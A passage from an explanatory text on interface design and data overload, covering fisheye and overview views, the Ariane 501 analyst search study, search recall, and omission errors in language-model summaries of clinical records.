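4. **Overlap.** Each page repeats a little of its neighbor, as the pages of a road atlas do. The page for pump A already includes the pipe to pump B and a small version of its flow reading.
5. **Spatial layout.** Every page has a permanent place in one large space, for example in the order in which water flows through the plant. She learns that the filters are to the left of the pumps and can go straight there.

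Researchers who study how people find their way in cities, among them Darken and Sibert, give a reason why the last technique should work. People remember places in a hierarchy, such as a shop within a district within a city, and they need landmarks and an organizing principle, such as Manhattan's street grid. A display network can provide both, but an operator who can rearrange it at will may never learn where anything is.

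Visual momentum has no unit of measurement, so experiments usually test one technique at a time. *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) describes a test of spatial layout in which people navigated documents. One interface had only two views, a readable page and a sheet of miniature pages in fixed positions. People navigated significantly faster with it than with scrolling, zooming and overview interfaces, especially when returning to pages they had already seen.

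An experiment at Wright State University came closer to supervisory control. Six graduate students ran a simulated factory in eight sessions, using four interfaces. Two showed the state of the factory in graphics that were all visible at once. The other two used letters and numbers on five displays that shared one area of the screen, so the students had to switch among them. On measures of production, all 36 significant differences between a graphical and a text interface favored the graphical one.

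That result is less decisive than it sounds. Many of the measures came from the same production figures, so they are not 36 independent findings. The graphical interfaces also differed from the others in both how they drew the data and how much switching they required, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the advantage came from visual momentum.

### Overview plus detail, zooming, and focus plus context

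An operator needs to see what she is working on in detail, along with some of what surrounds it. Cockburn and colleagues classify the ways of showing both mainly by how they separate the detail from its surroundings.

**Overview plus detail** displays show an overview and a detailed view at the same time, in separate places. Online maps do this when they include a small inset of the wider region. A scrollbar is also a simple overview, since its position and length show which part of a document is on the screen. In most current programs, moving the detailed view immediately moves the marker in the overview, but people can browse the overview without losing their place in the detailed view.

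**Zooming** uses the whole screen for one view and then for the other, so the operator has to remember what she saw before the change. A short animation between the views helps, and research suggests it should last between 0.3 and 1 second. Zooming can also change what the display draws, so that a pump is a colored dot from afar and a panel of readings up close. If the operator zooms in on an empty region, she may find nothing to show where she is, a problem researchers call desert fog.

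A **focus-plus-context** display shows one part in detail within a reduced view of the whole. The best-known kind is the fisheye view, named after the very wide-angle camera lens. Some fisheye views enlarge the center and squeeze the edges. Others don't change sizes but remove distant items that are unlikely to matter.

### Furnas's formula

Furnas, in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, a paper from 1986, gave a rule for deciding what to keep. He began with a well-known poster of the United States as a New Yorker sees it, with Manhattan drawn street by street and the rest of the country reduced to a few landmarks such as Chicago and the Rocky Mountains. Something far away has to be important to appear on the poster, while something nearby does not. In the formula, x is any item and y is the item in focus:

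degree of interest of x = prior importance of x − distance from x to y

For a hierarchy, Furnas subtracted one point of importance for each step an item sits below the top, and measured its distance as the number of steps along the branches to the focus. The display then shows every item whose interest reaches a chosen threshold.

Take a small plant with 15 items, and suppose the operator is looking at the flow through pump A:

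```
                        Importance   Distance   Interest
Plant                        0           3         -3
  Cooling                   -1           2         -3
    Pump A                  -2           1         -3
      Flow  (focus)         -3           0         -3
      Vibration             -3           2         -5
    Pump B                  -2           3         -5
      Flow                  -3           4         -7
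      Vibration             -3           4         -7
  Power                     -1           4         -5
    Generator               -2           5         -7
      Voltage               -3           6         -9
      Temperature           -3           6         -9
    Transformer             -2           5         -7
      Load                  -3           6         -9
      Oil temperature       -3           6         -9
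```

Pump B, for example, is two steps below the top and three steps from the focus (up to pump A, up to Cooling, then down to pump B). Its interest is therefore −2 − 3 = −5.

With a threshold of −3, the display shows only the focus and the three items above it. With −5 it adds the other reading for pump A, the other pump and the power system, for seven items in all. With −7 it shows 11. The saving grows with the size of the plant. A hierarchy with ten branches at each of four levels has 11,111 items, but a view limited to the focus, the items above it and all their siblings has 41.

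The formula's weakness is that the transformer's oil temperature still scores −9 and stays hidden if the oil overheats, because prior importance depends only on an item's place in the hierarchy. The formula is the fixed ranking that Woods and colleagues criticized, adjusted for where the operator is looking. A designer could add four points to any reading in alarm and to the items above it, which would raise the oil temperature's score to −5 and bring it into view along with its transformer, but in a major accident with 100 alarms the view would fill up again.

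### What the experiments found

Furnas tested his rule on 20 people, who saw excerpts from an unfamiliar botanical classification and had to decide which of two parts came first. They were right 52 percent of the time with two ordinary views, 64 percent with one ordinary and one fisheye view, and 75 percent with two fisheye views. Guessing would have given 50 percent. Furnas attributed the result to the structural information in the fisheye view, which people needed for the task, so any outline with the same headings might have done as well.

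Later results, which Cockburn and colleagues review, are mixed:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading scientific documents | People read fastest with a fisheye view but understood least. They read slowest with an overview and understood most. |
| Finding and fixing broken links in a network diagram | A fisheye view was faster than zooming, but it also let people expand several places at once. |
| Navigating program code | A fisheye view based on Furnas's formula was faster than a plain listing, and people preferred it. |
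| Identifying and moving file icons | Zooming was faster than a fisheye view. |
| Monitoring a network on a small mobile screen | Zooming was fastest. |
| Finding places on a map | When labels adapted to the zoom level, adding an overview slowed people down, though they preferred to have it. |

The results seem to depend on the kind of fisheye view people used. The code viewer showed only selected lines, as Furnas had proposed, while many of the less successful designs distorted the picture. In a 2006 paper, Furnas complained that researchers had concentrated on how to draw information when users care more about which information they get. But selection can cause problems too. The fisheye view in the document study shrank most paragraphs until the reader clicked on them, and people probably understood less because they read less.

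The labels on the reduced items also matter. In studies of a browser that squeezed the outer branches of a large tree toward the edge, people did well when the labels gave strong clues about what lay further along a branch. They did poorly when the clues were weak, and eye tracking showed that they then had trouble searching the crowded edges.

Most of these experiments involved documents, maps and files, so they are only indirect evidence about control rooms. An operator's data change while she looks at something else, which makes a hidden view more dangerous for her than for someone reading an article.

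### Distortion, extra panes and the choice of technique

Experiments partly support the objection that these techniques replace one burden with another. Distortion makes it hard to judge distances and directions. It can also move a target as the pointer approaches, as in the row of icons on Apple computers that swell under the cursor. This is a problem for an operator who has to click on a valve in an emergency.

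An overview takes up space and divides attention. In one experiment, people used maps and circuit diagrams on a sharp monitor set into a large, coarser projected picture, so that the surroundings continued past the monitor's edge without distortion. They worked up to 56 percent faster than with zooming or with separate overview and detail screens. In a driving simulation, people with separate screens also did significantly worse. These results support giving control rooms more display area. NRC also argues for this and observes that designers often decide how many monitors to install before they know what the monitors will have to show.

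*A Study-Based Guide to Multiple Visual Information Resolution Interface Designs* (2007) warns that too many levels of detail or too much data in the overview can distract people. Sometimes a mark at the edge of the window is enough, without another view. One design draws part of a circle around each object outside the view, and the arc's position and curve show the object's direction and distance.

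The table gives a reasonable first choice for common tasks.

| Task | First choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working on one part of a plant while watching the rest | A permanent overview beside the detail | Divided attention |
| Comparing readings from distant parts | Both pages side by side, or one page made for the comparison | Too little screen space |
| Inspecting a large diagram | Zooming with a short animation | Changes outside the view |
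| Following one branch of a deep hierarchy | A fisheye view that leaves out remote items | Hidden faults in other branches |
| Reading a long procedure | Miniature pages beside the text | Slower reading |
| Judging distances or clicking on moving symbols | A view without distortion | Loss of the surroundings |

Comparing distant readings depends on memory. Plumlee and Ware found that zooming was better when people had little to remember between views, and that several windows were better when they had a lot. An operator can zoom in and out to check whether one valve is open, but needs to see two patterns of eight temperatures together to match them.

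Cockburn and colleagues suggest letting users hide the overview to free up space. That suits a word processor, but in a control room at least one overview should probably stay in place. Operators under pressure tend not to open pages, and an overview they have closed can't alert them. A permanent overview also gives someone returning from an interruption a place to start. Tree structures are common outside control rooms too, such as in some displays of AI agents' logs, and there a fisheye view that leaves items out may be the better choice.

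A designer can find out which problem she has by recording the pages operators open during a few simulated faults. If they keep switching between two pages, the readings they are comparing belong on one page. If they open a page and leave it immediately, its label probably misled them. If they never open the page with the crucial reading, they had no reason to look for it. Better menus won't help much in that case, so some sign of the fault has to appear on a display they already have open.

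## Searching a large record without stopping too early

Well-linked displays help an operator reach a page once she knows she needs it. But someone searching thousands of reports or log entries usually can't see what she has missed and has to decide for herself when to stop. Premature closure means ending a search or diagnosis before finding evidence that would change the conclusion.

### The Ariane 501 study

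In the late 1990s, Patterson and colleagues watched ten intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, carry out such a search. The analysts had to explain why the first flight of a new European rocket, Ariane 501, failed on June 4, 1996, and what the immediate consequences were. The rocket exploded soon after lift-off because its guidance software came from a slower rocket, the Ariane 4, and could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. Most of the analysts had some related knowledge, but none had been following the program.

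The database held about 2,000 reports, and only about 5 percent were completely irrelevant. The researchers had picked out nine as especially informative. The analysts could search by keyword, browse dates and titles, and copy passages into a text editor. They thought aloud as they worked and then gave a spoken briefing, which the researchers checked on 20 points.

The researchers left out two of the ten analysts. One had investigated the loss of a different satellite. The other would not finish without a printer, because he normally compared reports side by side on paper and marked the discrepancies.

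The sessions lasted three to four hours, but the remaining eight analysts spent only 24 to 96 minutes on the analysis, so they probably stopped because they felt ready, not because they ran out of time.

### From 725 reports to three

One man, whom the researchers called participant 5, narrowed his search like this:

| Step | Reports |
|---|---|
| Whole database | about 2,000 |
| Mention "ESA" or the words "European", "space" and "agency" | 725 |
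| Date from after June 1, 1996 | 419 |
| Opened, mostly on the strength of date and title | 28 |
| Relied on heavily | 3 |

He ran no more keyword searches after reaching the set of 419 reports, which included seven of the nine best. According to the study's tables, he opened two of those seven, although its text says six.

The others worked in much the same way. Their final searches returned 22 to 419 reports, of which they opened 4 to 29 and relied on 1 to 4. Nobody broadened a search, and everybody missed some of the nine best reports without realizing it. The titles were little help in picking out the best reports. "Board faults Ariane 5 software" was one of them, while "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little in it.

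### Two groups of four

Four analysts relied on at least one of the nine best reports, and four did not. These are the averages for each group, recalculated where the published average doesn't match the individual results:

| | Relied on some of the best reports | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 min | 32 min |
| Reports read | 22 | 7 |
| Best reports opened | 3 | 0.5 |
| Accurate points in the briefing | 9 | 7.5 |
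| Inaccurate points | 0 | 1.5 |

Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, think the successful group succeeded because it was more persistent. They tested nine other explanations, such as experience and search skill, and found little support for any of them. But with four people in each group, these tests could have detected only very large differences. Two members of the successful group already knew that the failure involved reused guidance software. One of them searched for just "software" and "guidance", and his 66 results included seven of the nine best reports.

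Besides persisting, the successful four must have chosen better which reports to open. If they had opened the same number of reports at random from their final results, they would have opened about four of the best ones between them, but they opened 12.

The difference in errors could be due to chance. Five of the eight analysts made none, so a group of four chosen at random from the eight would have no errors about 7 percent of the time. The 1999 report also lists an error by a member of the successful group that it leaves out of its count. With that error included, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13 percent of the time. Both groups also had exceptions. One analyst read 29 reports in 73 minutes and got only five points right, and another made no errors after reading 12 reports in 27 minutes.

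The researchers formed the groups afterwards, according to which reports people had relied on. Someone who opens more reports is more likely to find a good one, and the good ones tended to be long and so took more time to read. The study therefore can't show that making a hurried analyst spend 78 minutes would prevent his errors. Patterson and colleagues call the statistics suggestive. The study is better evidence of how particular errors arose, because the researchers could trace them through what each analyst read and said.

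### How errors got into the briefings

Some errors came from default assumptions. One analyst said that insurance would cover the loss of the four Cluster research satellites on board. Satellites are often insured, but these were not, and he had found no evidence that they were in the documents he had opened.

Other errors came from inaccurate reports. A translated article attributed the rocket's abnormal swivel to the guidance system resetting itself in flight. In fact the system had shut down, and the rocket had treated its diagnostic data as steering commands. Participant 6 relied on the article. The last report he opened contradicted it, but he was reading that report to learn why testing had missed the fault, and he gave no sign of noticing the conflict. Participant 7 did notice a conflict and chose the later, untranslated report from a more authoritative source, but he overlooked support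 for his choice in another report he had already opened.

The hardest errors to catch came from reports that were correct when they appeared but later went out of date. Participant 6 said that the Cluster program was over, as a project scientist had declared just after the accident. None of the seven reports he had read mentioned the later decision to rebuild all four satellites. Checking a claim against two independent sources protects against false assumptions and wrong reports, but it may not help here, because two good sources from the same week can agree and both be out of date.

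A search term can make this worse. Three analysts in the less successful group included "1996", the year of the accident, in their searches. Only 14 to 27 percent of their results dated from after that year, compared with 33 to 44 percent for four analysts who did not use the term.

### Why searchers feel finished too soon

The analysts generally stopped when they could answer every part of the written question. They based their confidence on the quality of their sources and whether those sources agreed. None mentioned whether they had found the latest information. Participant 6 said, "I am very confident. Everybody agrees," but made three errors, more than anyone else.

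Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured this kind of misplaced confidence. Two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit wrote requests for information, and two paralegals searched the full text of nearly 40,000 documents to answer them. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, and they could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on each request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

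The researchers then randomly sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved, from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain relevant material. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they came from outside their results. Over 40 requests, the searches had found an average of 20 percent of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate because the samples did not cover the whole collection.

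The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because 79 percent of the documents they received were relevant. A searcher can read her results to judge precision, the share of them that is relevant, but not recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

Recall was low because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. They followed one device through five names and gave up after more than 40 hours.

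Each extra word that a document must contain makes recall worse. Suppose a searcher has a 60 percent chance of thinking of one useful word, which appears in 70 percent of the relevant documents, and a 50 percent chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60 percent. If these chances are independent, the probability that she uses both words and that a given relevant document contains both is:

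0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five words and each of the ten probabilities at 0.7, the result is under 3 percent. But people add words when a search returns too much.

Salton (1986), a specialist in text retrieval, replied that weighting the search terms better might have improved the results, although he agreed that the system was typical of its time. Modern search engines also match related words, so the 20 percent figure doesn't apply to them. But a searcher still sees the irrelevant documents in her results and not the relevant ones the search missed, so she can be misled in the same way.

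### Broader queries

The standard remedy is to group synonyms with OR and use AND only between different ideas. Participant 6 required "fail" together with either "destroy" or "explode", in any of their forms, although all three words describe the same event. He should have put them in one group and combined it with a separate idea, such as the satellites. If two synonyms each appear independently in half of the relevant documents, a search that requires both finds 25 percent of those documents, while a search that accepts either finds 75 percent.

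Blair and Maron found documents that people had missed by searching with extra synonyms, but finding the synonyms can take days. A language model can suggest dozens in seconds, which saves much of that time. Having the expert do the searching is less certain to help. When a lawyer repeated five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15 percent instead of 11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

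### Keeping track of conflicts and updates

Some analysts said they normally printed their reports and marked each theme with a highlighter to see which sources agreed. They admitted that they tended to drop this when they were busy. Software could make it cheaper by storing each copied passage with its source and date. Sorted by date, the passages about the Cluster satellites would have looked something like this:

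| Time of report | What it said |
|---|---|
| Just after the accident | The program will end |
| One month later | One satellite may be rebuilt |
| Two months later | One or all four will be rebuilt |
| Seven months later | All four will be rebuilt |

Anyone who sees only the first row should wonder what happened next. To find out, they have to search for reports about the satellites themselves, because later ones may hardly mention the accident.

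From the errors they had seen, Patterson and colleagues derived three criteria for any tool that is supposed to relieve data overload:

1. It should draw attention to highly informative data even when the analyst does not know to look for them.
2. It should help her track conflicts, revise her judgments about them and find updates.
3. It should help her avoid premature closure by broadening the search or bringing in other explanations.

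These criteria are harder to meet than the usual aims, such as summarizing every message. A tool could summarize each early report on Cluster perfectly and still leave the analyst with the wrong answer. In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001) turned the criteria into nine design ideas, including a tool that critiques search tactics and one that finds updates. They presented these as animated mock-ups, which can show that a design is feasible but not that analysts make fewer errors with it.

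### An explicit stopping rule

An analyst can guard against feeling finished too soon by deciding beforehand what she must have done before she stops. The following rule of thumb is based on the errors above, and neither study tested it:

- Every important claim has two sources that did not copy from each other.
- She has searched separately for the latest report on anything that could have changed.
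- A new search in different words has turned up nothing that alters the answer.
- She has looked for evidence for at least one other explanation.
- She has read a sample of the documents she had passed over.

A random sample of the documents a search leaves out can easily miss the few important ones. Participant 5 left about 1,600 reports out of his final results, including two of the nine best. If he had read 60 of them at random, he would have had a 93 percent chance of missing both. Random sampling works better for estimating how much ordinary relevant material is left. For rare, crucial documents, it makes more sense to sample where they are likely to be, as Blair and Maron did.

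The effort should also depend on the stakes. The analysts treated their task as a quick briefing for a supervisor and said they would check far more for a presentation to the President. That is reasonable, provided the supervisor knows how little they checked.

### Judging someone else's search

A supervisor often sees only the finished report. Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007), in *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, gave nine professional analysts two short reports on obstacles to importing liquefied natural gas into the United States. One report was supposedly based on 26 documents, five hypotheses and six consultations with others, and the other on seven documents, three hypotheses and one consultation. The participants judged which analysis was more rigorous, first from the reports alone and then with records of how each report's author had worked.

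Five of the nine participants changed their minds after seeing the records. Three switched to the more thorough analysis and two switched away from it, so the number who picked it rose from six to seven. Zelik and colleagues rightly conclude that insight into the process affects judgments of rigor, but the judgments hardly improved. The participants looked at similar clues but interpreted them differently; for example, some took consultation as a sign of care, and others as a sign that the author did not know the subject.

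Zelik and colleagues therefore proposed to define rigor as whether an analysis is sufficient for its purpose, instead of how closely it follows a standard procedure. They later developed a metric with eight attributes, which Duvenage lists in a magazine article for analysts. As questions, they are roughly these:

| Attribute | Question |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis exploration | Did the analyst consider several explanations? |
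| Information search | How widely and deeply did she look? |
| Information validation | Did she check her sources against one another? |
| Stance analysis | Did she allow for her sources' points of view? |
| Sensitivity analysis | Would the conclusion survive if a key source or assumption were wrong? |
| Specialist collaboration | Did she consult people who know the subject? |
| Information synthesis | Did she combine the findings or merely list them? |
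| Explanation critiquing | Did anyone else challenge her reasoning? |

The metric is useful as a checklist because it prompts a supervisor to ask about things a polished report can hide. Participant 6's briefing would have scored poorly on search and validation, however sure he sounded. But the 2007 study had no correct answer to compare the reports with, so it can't show that rigorous analyses are more often right. The checklist has no separate line for updates, so a supervisor should also ask about them.

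### What AI search assistants do to reading

Recent studies disagree on whether AI assistants widen or narrow what people read, partly because they count different things. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared news readers whose searches returned AI answers with a control group. The readers with AI answers read 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they read about 6 percent more articles overall. They went straight to another search 22 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in the control group, and opened a source cited in the answer after only 14 percent of searches. An assistant can therefore widen what people read if they keep asking questions, but narrow it if they stop at the first good answer.

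There is also evidence that scientists who use language models draw on a wider range of work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that after Microsoft added an AI chat to its Bing search engine, people who came to a large archive of papers through Bing opened books at a 26 percent higher rate. Scholars who adopted language models also cited more books and more recent, less-cited work. But not everyone who uses Bing uses its chat, and scholars who adopt new tools early may differ from others in what they read.

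The choice of assistant also affects which sources a search finds. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines returned fewer sources than traditional ones, and that only 38 percent of the web domains they returned also appeared in traditional results, though their sources were less concentrated on a few sites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) ran 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could return very different sources on different systems. Putting an important question to two systems is therefore an easy way to broaden a search.

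More reading does not guarantee better conclusions. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) linked financial analysts' use of an AI research tool to less accurate forecasts. It attributes this to overload, since the analysts still had to check, rank and combine the extra information. In an experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people with an AI search tool finished faster and were about as accurate as others when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025) compared Bing with its AI version and found signs that users of the AI version skipped the stage of working out what to look for.

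None of these studies repeated the Ariane test, in which professionals searched a fixed collection whose best reports, conflicts and updates the researchers already knew. The test is well worth repeating with today's assistants. A language model can go through all 2,000 reports, so the analyst no longer has to pick 28 by their titles, but the wrong and outdated reports are still among them. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) proposed that AI systems search all available data for evidence both for and against an analyst's leading hypotheses. An analyst can now ask an assistant to do this and to find the latest report on each claim. She should then open the reports it cites. Two requests for updates could have prevented two of Participant 6's three errors: his mistake about the satellites and his underestimate of the delay to the next launch.

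## Using machine summaries and checking what they omit

An AI assistant that has read 2,000 reports still has to give the analyst a summary short enough to read. As with a filter, she sees only what the assistant selected. An omission error occurs when a summary leaves out something its reader needed.

### How a language model shortens a long record

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a tool at UC San Diego with a window of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which had to hold both the notes and the summary. One physician complained that it had room for only two notes. Some newer models have windows of 400,000 tokens or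 more, but a large record can exceed that, and longer inputs are slower and more expensive to process. Developers therefore often divide the work into steps, each of which can omit facts.

In one step, the program splits the record into pieces and the model summarizes each piece separately, so facts that matter only in combination may end up in different pieces. Suppose a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, was 0.7 milligrams per deciliter in January, 0.9 in May and 1.1 in September. Each value is normal for many adults, so the model may write "kidney function normal" three times. No single piece shows the 57 percent rise, which could be an early sign of kidney trouble.

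Another approach is retrieval, in which the program looks for passages close to the request in wording or meaning and gives the model only those. A request about kidney disease may miss a note about the painkillers the patient takes for her back, although some painkillers can damage the kidneys. Lawyers' searches failed similarly when they missed documents that called an accident an "unfortunate situation".

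Merging combines the partial summaries and cuts the result to length. It tends to keep statements that occur in many pieces and can easily drop a fact that occurs only once, even if that fact is the most important one. In the kidney example, merging reduces three reports of normal function to one and drops the dates and values that would have shown the rise.

A program can also revise a summary as it reads through the record. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a Stanford tool that drafted a summary from the patient's history and latest note, then revised it using the notes in date order. This way, later notes can correct earlier ones, but each revision could also drop information.

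Extra steps can make a summary worse. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. The model wrote the note directly in one version, and in another it first broke the transcript into short facts and wrote the note from those.

| Errors in 25 notes | Written directly | Facts extracted first |
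|---|---|---|
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |
| Major fabrications | 4 | 25 |
| Minor fabrications | 5 | 29 |

The transcripts averaged only about 110 sentences, so this tested the effect of adding a step, not of splitting a long record. A better extraction prompt might also have done less harm.

A model that can read everything at once avoids some of these losses. Early models also tended to overlook facts in the middle of long inputs, but Queen and Zou (2026, *The shelf life of LLM findings*) tested 50 well-known findings on 20 newer models and concluded that this one no longer held. The model still has to choose what to include. A UC San Diego physician noticed that a summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarized.

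### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement that the record does not support. In another UC San Diego case, a cardiology note described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe", but the summary called it "moderate". A reader who doubts that word can check it against the note. But nothing in the summary that omitted the transplant assessment would prompt her to check. She would discover the omission only if she already knew about the assessment or read the notes, which the summary was meant to spare her from doing.

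A summary alone also doesn't show why a topic is missing. If it doesn't mention allergies, the patient may have none, nobody may have asked about them, or the model may have left them out.

Kahl and colleagues write that missing information is harder to detect than fabrications, which is very plausible, but they did not test it. TechTarget quotes the Stanford researchers as writing that the omissions in their pilot "were identifiable during physician review". But physicians had reported those omissions, so the count excludes any they missed. They were also reviewing summaries for their own unit, and a doctor who has never met the patient has much less to check a summary against.

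A proper test would remove an important fact from some summaries and count how many readers ask about it or find it in the record. It should include readers who know the case and readers who don't. Neither the UC San Diego study nor the Stanford pilot ran such a test, so their omission counts are best treated as minimums.

Two independent reviewers' findings can be compared to estimate roughly how many omissions both missed. Suppose one finds 12 omissions in a set of summaries and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer caught half of the omissions the first one found, so her 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four that neither saw. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewers are likely to find the same easy omissions and miss the same hard ones.

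### Counting omissions

The most direct way to measure omissions is to compare the summary with a list of what it should contain. Someone who knows the work reads the full record and writes down the facts that the reader needs, preferably before seeing the summary. Then

recall = needed facts in the summary ÷ all needed facts

This treats all facts as equally important. To allow for harm, the reviewer can give each fact a weight and divide the weight of the facts included by the total weight. Suppose a chart has 20 needed facts. A penicillin allergy has a weight of 10, four other facts have a weight of 3 each, and the remaining 15 have a weight of 1, for a total of 37. These are the scores for two summaries:

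| What the summary omits | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two minor facts | 90% | 95% |
| The penicillin allergy | 95% | 73% |

The weights are a matter of judgment, so it is worth having several people set them.

Asgari and colleagues at Tortus AI, which sells such software, used a simpler scheme. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and every sentence of the transcript with the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

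| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

The notes had nine times as many omissions as fabrications, and more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications. The omission rate is only a little over twice the fabrication rate because it is a share of the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes, while the fabrication rate is a share of the notes.

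The 3.45 percent is a share of all the sentences in the transcripts, including greetings, repetition and small talk that no note should contain, so the model could have lost a larger share of the needed facts. If only 30 of the 110 sentences in an average transcript held something the note needed, losing 3.8 of them would mean losing about 13 percent.

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by humans contain at least one error and four omissions on average, so the model's 3.8 omissions may not be unusual. But researchers in different studies count differently, and only a comparison on the same consultations could show whether the model omits more than people do.

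Scoring summaries against a standard list of fields makes the scores easier to compare. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study in newborn intensive care, scored summaries written by clinicians and by a model against the full chart, field by field. Another language model did the scoring, using criteria that clinicians had helped design, and separated omissions from unsupported statements and contradictions. But a fact that matters only for one unusual patient may not have a field, and then omitting it does not lower the score.

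### How small losses add up

Suppose a reader needs 20 facts and the summary drops each one independently with a probability of 3 percent. The chance that all 20 survive is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, so

chance of at least one omission = 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46

Nearly half of the summaries would lack something the reader needs, even though the model keeps 97 percent of the facts. The table shows how the chance of such an omission depends on the number of facts and the loss rate.

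| Needed facts | 1% lost | 3% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 99% |

If a program summarizes in three steps and each step loses 3 percent of the facts that reach it, the chance of losing at least one of 20 facts is 84 percent, compared with 46 percent for a single step. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the whole process could lose only about one fact in 400.

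In practice, omissions are often not independent. If the program skips a whole note, it may omit six facts at once. If the average loss stayed the same, only one summary in ten would have a gap, but that summary would lack six of its 20 facts. Designers should look at how omissions are distributed as well as their average number.

### What doctors found in clinical summaries

Doctors have reported omissions much more often than fabrications. At UC San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. They made 46 comments about missing information, 5 about fabricated or erroneous information, and 71 positive comments. In the Stanford pilot, physicians found omissions in 25 percent of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 percent, and fabrications in 2 percent.

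Estimates of how often summaries are incomplete vary widely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits, and Kahl and colleagues report that 47 percent of its summaries omitted relevant information. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, conducted in a Dutch hospital, found that 20 summaries, or 6.8 percent, scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of those 20 lacked the course of the patient's illness, an important omission. The percentages aren't comparable, because a single missing fact counts as an omission in the first study but may barely lower the score in the second.

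Most of the errors seem to have been harmless. The Stanford physicians thought 88 percent of the summaries had no potential for harm, and the emergency study found a low average potential for harm per error. Neither result rules out rare, serious omissions, and 100 summaries are too few to measure how often they occur. The Stanford tool sometimes failed to convey that a diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering others. Such an omission could encourage premature closure, because the next doctor sees a diagnosis that appears settled and has no reason to keep looking.

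These results may be too pessimistic about current models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study that used it appeared online. The UC San Diego tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and 27 of the physicians' comments concerned technical limits such as its small context window.

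Better instructions also helped. In one comparison by Asgari and colleagues, a new prompt cut major omissions in 25 notes from 24 to 10 and major fabrications from 4 to 1. It dropped the old prompt's warning that every decision was "life or death" and specified in more detail what to record. The researchers refined their prompts over repeated trials on these consultations, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

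### Can a machine judge relevance in context?

Woods and colleagues called people "the only extant competence model" for finding what matters when its importance depends on context, meaning that nothing else was known to be able to do it. They also argued that giving the task to a machine doesn't remove the difficulty, because the machine has to take context into account too. Language models put the first claim in doubt, but the second may still hold.

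The diagnostic programs of the mid-1980s, which bogged down in sensor data until developers gave them context, support both claims. Language models differ from them in several ways:

| | Diagnostic programs of the 1980s | Current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Readings from a particular process | Text on almost any subject |
| Source of expectations | A model of the process that developers supplied | Patterns learned from large amounts of text, plus the request and the record |
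| Typical failure | Getting stuck on unimportant changes | A fluent summary that omits or misjudges something important |
| Can the user see the failure? | Usually at once | Often not |

Language models can sometimes identify what matters in a particular case. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers compared one-line summaries by physicians and by a model without knowing which was which. One reviewer preferred the model's summary because the physician's had apparently left out a history of irregular heartbeat, which could have made the patient dizzy before a fall. A fixed ranking misses this kind of connection. Other reviewers preferred the physician's summary for similar reasons, such as its mention of earlier drug-resistant bacteria in the urine of a patient with abdominal pain. These comments show that a model can make such connections,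 but not how reliably it does so.

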